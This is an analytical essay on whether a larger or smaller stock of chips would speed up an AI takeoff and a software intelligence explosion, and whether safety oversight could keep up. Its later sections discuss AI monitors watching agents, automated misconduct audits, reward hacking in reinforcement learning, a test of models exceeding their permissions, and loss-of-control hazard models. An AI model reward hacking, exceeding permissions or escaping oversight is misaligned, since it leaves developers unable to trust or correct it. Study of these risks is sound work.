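Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) says the older trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

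These figures fit poorly with the theory behind the forecast, though they don't contradict the forecast itself, because the slowdown in compute hasn't happened yet. Time horizons are growing almost twice as fast as before, so under the theory R&D compute should be too. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute doesn't show such a speedup. Help from AI may be part of the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably mainly because AI now assists the research. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out, since they assume that compute limits research and that extra labour, human or AI, makes no difference.

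The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

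Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The Llama and Qwen models are old and could do only short tasks, so some of their 2.8-fold gain may have come from the easy part of the scale.

Time horizons are also a poor measure of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

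### Reinforcement learning

A developer with spare chips doesn't have to train a new model from the beginning. It can give an existing one more practice through reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the results with an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R + (A - R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here R is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used and B sets the steepness. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and B is 1. Increasing compute from a tenth of M to M raises its success rate from 25% to 50%. Another factor of ten raises it to 75%, but the next adds less than five percentage points.

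How much a model gains from ten times the compute depends on how close it is to its ceiling, which a developer can't measure reliably without a run long enough to reach it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that predictions for mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute, far short of a tenfold increase, and that predictions for coding and planning were less reliable.

Reinforcement learning also works better on a model that already predicts text well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found correlations of -0.93 to -0.99 between a model's loss after its initial training and its success rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A developer that uses its new chips for more reinforcement learning on an old model will probably gain less than one that starts from a better model.

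Companies have already tried large increases in compute. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments that these increases might have produced eight-hour time horizons by then. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically.

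More reinforcement learning can start as soon as chips are free, so it is usually a quicker way to use them than training a new model. But developers need enough suitable tasks and a reliable way to grade the model's attempts. The model also has to finish those attempts before developers can use the results to improve it. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but don't make a long attempt finish much sooner.

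### Longer reasoning

The fastest way to make a model more capable with extra compute is to let a trained model reason for longer before it answers. Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps of their addition task models could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, a version that reasons first, managed more than 100. With reasoning, GPT-5 did more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432. Reasoning also stopped models from becoming more likely to make mistakes after seeing earlier ones. Some of R1's advantage comes from the additional training that taught it to reason, so a developer can't get the whole gain just by giving more time to a model without that training.

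The steps in a chain of reasoning have to run in order, so ten times as many chips can't produce one long chain ten times as fast, but they can run ten attempts side by side. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. The developer still has to recognise the right answer, which can be easy for code with good tests and very hard for a research plan. Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel answers did not give the same benefit as using a larger model.

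### How software progress depends on scale

More compute can also lead to better software. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that some improvements in algorithms become possible, or worth using, only at larger scales.

By the corrected formula, a developer using Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training text could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. But Gopher's 300 billion training tokens were already about right for a model with 15 billion parameters, so at that size the new balance would have saved almost nothing. Finding this balance also took hundreds of training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues think that Kaplan and colleagues missed it partly because most of their models were too small.

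A sudden increase in compute would therefore have a second, slower effect as developers used it to find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If R&D compute rises tenfold and software has time to catch up, their equations give a time horizon almost eight times as long. In a version of their model that also includes a fixed number of human researchers, the time horizon is about four times as long.

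### How large a jump could ten times the compute cause?

With current software, the best estimate is that a model trained with ten times the compute would have a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. That would raise the current record from 27 hours to about 77, or nearly two working weeks. AI would improve that much anyway in five or six months at the latest pace, or in ten or eleven months at the pace of 2019 to 2025. A developer that suddenly had ten times the compute could therefore gain perhaps half a year to a year of progress, and more later if its software improved too. Some abilities could improve much more than the average.

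The new model would take months to develop. A training run ten times as large as Grok 4's would occupy all of OpenAI's late 2025 chips for about 40 days, leaving none for customers. With a third of those chips, the run would take four months, not counting preparation and testing.

A shortage of text might at first only slightly reduce the gains from extra compute. By the corrected formula, a developer at Chinchilla's scale that used ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text would remove 29% of the reducible error, compared with 34% if it also added text. Another tenfold increase without new text would remove only 18% of what was left. Current models train on far more text than Chinchilla did, so these percentages may not apply to them.

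Engineering is the hardest limit to estimate. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier, but doesn't know how much better. The smaller run helps the developer find problems that could otherwise waste months of work on a much larger cluster. A cautious developer might therefore train an intermediate model first, which would delay the largest one but also give people a chance to see some of its abilities in a weaker form.

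## How much does compute set the pace when AI does AI research?

A better model can also do some of the research that leads to the next one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Small gains like this can compound, because better software makes better AI, which can then improve the software further. If each round takes less time than the one before, progress speeds up even without more chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

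This loop depends less on chips if a developer that is short of compute for experiments can make up for it with more or better researchers.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Economists would answer with a production function, a formula for the output that a combination of inputs gives. In AI research the inputs are labour, L, meaning the people and AI agents who think of ideas and write code, and the compute for experiments, K. Whitfill and Wu combine them into research effort, F:

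F = [γ × K^((σ-1)/σ) + (1-γ) × L^((σ-1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ-1))

Here γ is the weight of compute relative to labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and researchers who lack compute can compensate by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers mostly produce ideas that nobody has the chips to test. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1-γ).

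Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and a developer adds AI researchers without adding compute for experiments. Research effort then grows by these factors:

| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort, but if σ is 2, a thousand times as many researchers would increase research effort enormously.

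Software quality, A, then improves at a rate that depends on this effort:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The constant θ sets the overall speed. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can do a human researcher's whole job, labour grows with software efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

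Whitfill and Wu work out when AI doing AI research leads to explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and compute are substitutes, φ + λ must be greater than 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. If they are complements, research effort has an upper limit, and φ alone must be greater than 1. In that case a fixed team of humans could have produced explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

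The value of σ matters less for whether more chips would speed up research. In this formula, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies research effort by ten, whatever the value of σ. A developer with ten times the chips could run ten times as many AI researchers and give each as much compute for experiments as before. If the inputs are complements and AI researchers are already plentiful, the developer could get nearly the whole gain by using the extra chips only for experiments. People who expect a compute shortage to slow a takeoff therefore have a strong reason to think extra chips would speed one up.

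### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what companies had bought. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. For a company that keeps its costs down, the formula for research effort implies:

ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The data covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with one observation per company per year and 27 in total. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute per employee had risen by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, so compute and employees looked like strong substitutes.

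They then allowed for the growing size of the best models. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one, in which case researchers need experiments near frontier scale. The number they can run is proportional to research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. With this number in place of K, the estimate of σ was -0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

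The two versions give different results because they use different prices for compute, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies put a growing share of their money into compute, as they would if it could replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept spending a growing share on these experiments as they became more expensive, so they probably had no good replacement for them.

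We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to research and experiments. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant. But the assumption also holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on changes in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong".

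The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, with a different method of calculating the price of compute. The second estimate stays near zero or below in nearly every check.

The history of scaling laws partly supports both views. Hoffmann and colleagues found the better balance of model size and training text mostly by using runs far smaller than Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues had missed it using even smaller models. Small experiments can evidently replace large ones, but only if they are big enough to show the effect.

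### Fast progress on a fixed stock of chips

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model of takeoff covered all the main inputs to AI progress. In it, spending on chips grows, research improves the hardware, and AI takes over more and more of the work. New chips might therefore account for much of a fast takeoff in such a model. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden published a narrower model with Forethought, which starts when AI has automated all AI research and holds compute constant from then on.

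The model sets σ to 1, between the two estimates above. With compute fixed and labour proportional to software, the equations reduce to:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λα - β)

Here α is the share of research effort that comes from labour, λ is again the penalty for working in parallel, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β - λα) times as long as the one before. With Forethought's median values of 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, this factor is 2^-0.05, or about 0.97. Each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so progress accelerates slightly.

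Progress speeds up if the ratio λα/β, called r, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Forethought started from computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. It raised this figure to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because the original figure left out improvements made after the main training. It then lowered the estimate to 1.7 because neither the number of experiments nor the scale of the hardware would grow, and to 1.2 because good ideas would become scarcer. Assuming that no new chips arrive therefore more than halves r and brings it close to 1.

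Progress also speeds up immediately when AI takes over the research. Forethought considers replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but in the model it makes software progress only about 15 times as fast, a factor of 2.8 from the extra researchers multiplied by 5.5 from the faster thinking. Forethought uses a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

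Software accounted for about half of recent AI progress in Forethought's model. If software progress became eight times faster, one year would therefore bring about four years' worth of overall progress, even before any speedup from the feedback loop. Forethought ran many simulations with different values and found about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. It also found a 40% chance that three years of progress would take four months or less.

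Six years of progress at the recent pace would increase effective compute a millionfold. Forethought cites one rough conversion by which that gain could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million much more capable ones running on the same chips.

These results are strong evidence that a fast takeoff does not need a growing supply of chips. If they are roughly right, a developer could make several years' worth of progress before new data centres opened. Halting chip production on the day AI automated research would remove one source of speed, but the feedback loop would continue.

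The number of chips already installed would still matter. In Forethought's equations, the speed of software progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power of 0.6. With ten times the chips for both AI researchers and experiments, progress would be about four times as fast (10^0.6) at the same level of software. If all the new chips went to experiments, it would be about twice as fast.

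Forethought describes the model as a rough calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. The weakest number is the estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The model allows for gains of between 6 and 16 factors of ten, based largely on guesses about how much more efficiently an ideal system could learn than a human brain. The largest documented gain Forethought mentions is an increase of about a hundredfold, over three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. The simulations also assume that the developer never pauses to check that its systems are safe, so they estimate how fast progress could be if nobody deliberately slowed it.

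### What would a tenfold cut in compute do?

A more direct way to find out how much the stock of chips matters is to compare how long two developers that have just reached the same capability would take to reach the next milestone. One keeps its R&D compute at the current level. The other loses nine-tenths of its chips and divides the rest between experiments, AI researchers and training in the same proportions as before.

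Let C be the capability of the best model, measured in effective compute. T is the number of operations a year that go into training, and A is again the quality of the software. Each operation adds more capability when the software is better:

dC/dt = T × A

Many earlier models, including Davidson's from 2023, instead multiply today's software by all the training compute a developer has ever used. They therefore understate how much a cut in compute would slow progress. In these models, a new algorithm automatically improves training runs from years ago, so progress could continue at half its old speed or more with very little new training. In reality, the developer has to use compute to train with the new algorithm before any model benefits from it.

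Software improves with research effort, R, but gets harder to improve as it gets better:

growth rate of A = R / A^b

The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. A second exponent, e, measures how much research effort, R, depends on compute. A tenfold cut in compute divides R by 10^e, which is about 3.2 if e is 0.5.

#### Deriving the slowdown

The growth rate of capability, g, is the yearly gain divided by the current level:

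g = T × A / C

After the cut, T stays constant. The growth rate of g is then the growth rate of A minus g itself. If capability is growing faster than software, g falls, and if it is growing more slowly, g rises. The two growth rates therefore converge. The cut makes g drop tenfold at first, because training has dropped tenfold, but it then recovers until capability and software are growing at the same rate:

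T × A / C = R / A^b

Multiplying both sides by A^b × C / T gives the software quality that goes with each level of capability:

A^(1+b) = R × C / T

Now compare the two developers at the same C. The one with fewer chips has T/10 in place of T and R/10^e in place of R. The right-hand side is therefore 10^(1-e) times as large, and the developer's software must be better by a factor of:

A(cut) / A(full) = 10^((1-e)/(1+b))

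It needs better software because it has less training compute. The slowdown, N, is the ratio of the two growth rates:

N = [T × A(full) / C] / [(T/10) × A(cut) / C] = 10 × A(full) / A(cut)

Substituting the software ratio gives:

N = 10^(1 - (1-e)/(1+b)) = 10^((e+b)/(1+b))

C cancels out, so the slowdown is the same at every level of capability, and the whole takeoff takes N times as long. R may rise as AI gets better at research, but it cancels out too because the comparison is between equally capable systems.

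#### What the formula implies

If b is close to zero, software hardly gets harder to improve, and N is 10^e. The developer can make up for the lost training with better software, so only the slower research holds it back. If b is very large, N is close to 10, because the software can barely improve and progress depends on training compute. N is also 10 if e is 1, whatever b is. Between these extremes the slowdown is:

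| | b = 0.25 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| e = 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| e = 0.8 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

In simulations that add this account of training to the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool for AI takeoff, takeoff on a fixed stock of chips takes a median of about six times as long if the stock is a tenth the size. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times as long.

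Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. The next largest source is how much research depends on experiments, which the forecasters estimated by asking AI researchers. In interviews for *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of a fast takeoff, researchers thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%, which corresponds to a fairly low e of about 0.22. With that e and a b of 1, the slowdown would be about fourfold. Forethought's median values, an e of 0.6 and a b of 0.25, give a 4.8-fold slowdown, although the two models measure software quality differently.

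The interviewed researchers were thinking about their own jobs, in which skilled people are scarce. During a takeoff, there would be plenty of AIs to do the research but experiments would be scarce, so losing chips would probably do more damage. In the simulations, the median slowdown is only about 5 if the cut in chips comes two years before AI automates coding.

The formula may also understate the slowdown, because it treats AI development as one continuous training run. Developers sometimes have to start again with a new design, which would be much harder with a tenth of the chips.

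#### Does the result work in reverse?

The same algebra applies when compute increases. With ten times the compute, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two months. This prediction is less reliable than the prediction of a slowdown.

One reason is that e may not be constant. Developers usually learn more from the first few experiments on an idea than from later ones, and a developer with ten times the compute would eventually run out of useful things to test. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. If a training run needs weeks, a two-month takeoff would have room for only a few of them. Neither limit applies when chips are removed.

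The comparison also assumes that the extra compute goes to one developer's R&D, but a tenfold rise in the world's stock of compute might go mostly to its competitors or to serving customers. A sixfold speed-up is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of having ten times the compute. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because a developer could leave extra chips idle if they didn't help.

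### Measurements at Anthropic

All these models require an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, and the best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI.

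Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

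Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that progress in the public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration much more likely.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. For now, AI is mostly making human researchers faster. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

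Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could still disclose its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but outsiders have to trust its judgment on the points that would show how much compute matters. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who saw the evidence, thought much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

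METR's findings bear on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models.

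#### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, because labour is only one input. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capability depends on both training compute and software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace of capability progress. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of about four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the factor currently needed at perhaps ten. This means each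 researcher doing everything ten times as fast, which is worth much more than ten times as many researchers.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's estimate. Such reports are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised an earlier staff survey for "mostly capturing vibes" and not measuring a clearly defined kind of speed-up.

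More objective measures also suggest a substantial gain, though they don't confirm a tenfold one. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

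METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so the speed-up over working without it could be larger. The trial also covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and much of AI research is harder to judge.

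#### The part played by R&D compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but training compute is only part of R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Accounting for the extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

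Tadepalli uses an equation from Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour doubles relative to its old trend and compute doesn't, software progress is 1.46 times as fast. If both double, progress is twice as fast. An outsider who saw only that doubled pace and credited it all to AI would think AI had made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, when it had only made them twice as productive.

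The argument relies on reasoning about a company's incentives, because Anthropic has not published a long enough record of its R&D compute to test it. Even if the argument is right, the feedback loop could still be harmful. On Tadepalli's account, better AI leads the company to buy more chips, which then make better AI more valuable. A large supply of chips would matter more in this case, because the loop would depend on how quickly the developer could get them.

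Better data would help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their compute. A few years of such figures from several companies would allow a much better estimate of σ than Whitfill and Wu could make.

### Could a shortage of compute still stop the loop?

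According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that software progress could continue on its own beyond about a tenfold gain. At the recent pace, that is roughly a year's worth of AI progress. An intelligence explosion of that size would end before most of the dangers Forethought describes could develop.

The argument for such a limit is that every promising idea eventually needs a test at large scale. AIs could write the code and analyse the results within minutes, but they would still have to wait for the experiment to run. Even with every other delay removed, progress would be only as fast as the chips allowed. These tests also need more compute as models grow.

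METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. The public evidence against a bottleneck is also limited, because a compute bottleneck is hard to see until labour becomes plentiful. In the table at the start, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.5, whether or not compute is easy to replace. The cases differ clearly only when labour increases tenfold.

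Cotra's estimate puts Anthropic at about that point. If it is correct, and if compute for experiments has stayed on its old trend, labour and compute are already unlikely to be strong complements. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could have more than doubled the pace of software progress, and Cotra thinks progress is two to three times as fast. If Tadepalli is right about R&D compute, the same acceleration is compatible with much stronger bottlenecks.

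This evidence best supports a middle position. AI labour could probably replace some experiments, allowing rapid progress on existing chips for a time, but each further gain would depend more heavily on compute. An extra chip would then be far more useful to a developer than it was before this stage.

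## Can oversight keep up as compute and capability grow?

The chips that speed up AI research can speed up some kinds of oversight too. A developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many automated tests and have AI systems read far more of what its agents write. But extra chips don't increase the number of experienced investigators or help a legislature agree on new rules sooner.

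### Oversight that compute can buy

Anthropic makes heavy use of automated audits, which put a model through invented situations and look for misconduct. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 situations, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of its safety report. If the sessions are independent, ten times as many chips could run 23,000 in the same time.

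A developer can also have AI systems monitor its agents while they work. A monitor a tenth of the size of the model it watches needs about a tenth of the compute to read everything that model writes. It may need even less, because chips process text more efficiently when reading it than when generating it. This proportion doesn't change with the number of copies running, so the developer can keep monitoring them all as its stock of chips grows if it keeps setting aside the same share of compute.

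Developers can even use compute to run some checks before training starts. Reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developer wanted. *SimHack* (2026) presents a tool that predicts when reward hacking will become detectable in a planned training run. The tool correctly predicted how the onset shifted when the researchers changed the size of the model, the learning rate or the order of the tasks. They recommend it for comparing the risks of different training plans, but don't expect it to match a real run in every detail.

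### Oversight that takes time

Other parts of oversight depend on people understanding something new. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. The company can run this test on as many chips as it likes, but people first had to learn from the incident what to test.

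Interpreting the results also takes time. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, on 3 September and revised it six days later. In the revision, the company clarified which tests it had built after training the model and added that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

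Studying a model's internals takes both compute and human judgment. Computers can search through millions of internal signals quickly, but researchers still have to decide what a signal means and whether it would mean the same thing in another situation.

Human work limits how much extra chips can shorten a safety review. Suppose a review takes eight weeks, six for tests that can run in parallel and two for people to interpret the results. Ten times as many chips would cut the tests to 0.6 weeks and the whole review to 2.6, but even unlimited chips couldn't cut it below two. If the tenfold increase also made AI progress six times as fast, which is the upper estimate, AI would advance as far during the 2.6-week review as it previously did in nearly 16 weeks.

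*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes reserving people's time for important decisions. Automated checks would cover every change that AI agents make to a program, and accountable people would make the final decision on anything that altered an earlier decision. This works while important decisions are rare. They might become common in a takeoff, because the developer would have to decide more often whether to train a new model, release it or give it more authority.

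### Capability, safety knowledge and danger in a takeoff

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the race between capability and learning with a few equations. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses them to study how long a pause can last before a rival could catch up, but they also describe precisely why speed might be dangerous.

Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows each month by:

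F' = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the developer's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share used for capability research. ε is 0.5, so quadrupling that compute only doubles the pace of the research. φ(F) is how productive AI with capability F is at research, and it rises tenfold between F = 0.5 and F = 1. A developer at full speed uses half its compute for capability research and 5% for safety research. It reaches F = 0.5 after about 15 months and F = 1 only three months later.

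The catastrophe in the equations is a catastrophic failure or loss of control. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet, is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × F'] × exp(-S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. The second is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every gain in capability. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan compares the first to the danger of each day a climber spends high on a mountain and the second to the danger of each stretch climbed.

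S is safety knowledge, and it reduces both dangers. It grows at a rate that depends on s, the share of compute for safety research:

S' = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × (s / 5%)^0.5]

A year at the usual 5% raises S by 1.03, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by exp(-1.03), or about 0.36.

#### Why speed matters only through learning

Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 - exp(-H). Suppose that S stays fixed. The danger from training then adds up to:

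∫ k(F) × F' dt = ∫ k(F) dF

F' dt is the capability gained in a short time, so the total danger from training doesn't depend on speed. A developer that moves twice as fast has twice the danger per month from training, but for half as many months. The danger from having the systems in use, ∫ h(F) dt, halves because AI spends half as long at each capability level. Moving faster is therefore safer at fixed S.

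Speed raises the risk in these equations only because the developer has learned less about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. The table shows how much this matters, using Gan's baseline constants and changing only the number of chips. The third column keeps Gan's assumption that safety knowledge grows at the same monthly rate however many chips there are. The fourth assumes that the developer knows as much about safety at each level as it does in the baseline.

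| Chips | Length of takeoff | Risk if knowledge grows with time | Risk if knowledge keeps up with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 33 months | 40% | 81% |
| Baseline | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| Ten times | 8 months | 90% | 65% |

Ten times the chips could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether safety research keeps up. The chips affect speed less here than in the earlier calculation of a sixfold slowdown, partly because compute keeps growing during the takeoff.

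#### What the equations assume

The scenario's baseline risk of 75% is an input taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and reflects that group's judgement. Gan treats it as the top of a range and also considers 25%. With a 25% baseline and nothing else changed, ten times the chips would raise the risk to 38%.

The value of extra time is also an assumption. Gan set the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing and compute held constant, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. That target is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, but the group made it about a system of safety reviews, and Gan applied it to a pause. If a year of research would teach developers much less, speed would matter less.

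Gan's most important assumption for the question of chips is that safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, not the amount. Gan lists this as a limitation. It leaves out most of what more chips could do for oversight, such as running more audits and monitors, so the 90% is probably too high on that account. The 65% assumes the opposite extreme, that safety learning speeds up exactly as much as capability.

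A developer could try to make up for a shorter takeoff by giving safety research a larger share of its compute. To learn as much in 8 months as in 18, it would have to learn about 2.3 times as fast. By Gan's formula, that would take 63% of its compute, which is impossible while half goes to making models more capable. Even if it stopped serving customers and gave safety research the other half, it would learn only 2.1 times as fast.

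Smaller transfers can still substantially reduce the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, could cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in capability. If the baseline risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff. Early transfers help most because the resulting knowledge protects against all later risks.

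The equations treat safety knowledge as a single number that never goes out of date, although methods that work on one kind of AI may fail on the next. They also leave out near misses, in which people see a failure, stop the system and fix it. Extra time would be more valuable if it allowed such recoveries. Finally, they assume that the danger of training depends on the total rise in capability, not on the size of each step. If one big step leaves more unknown than several small ones, moving fast is dangerous even when S stays the same.

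The baseline leaves little time for the slow parts of oversight. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which lasts about three months at full speed. An investigation as long as METR's at Anthropic would take up nearly all of that time.

### Can weaker AI oversee stronger AI?

If people are too slow to check AI systems, a developer will have to rely on AI to do it. The developer may have good reason to trust only its older, weaker systems, so the checker will often be less capable than the system it checks.

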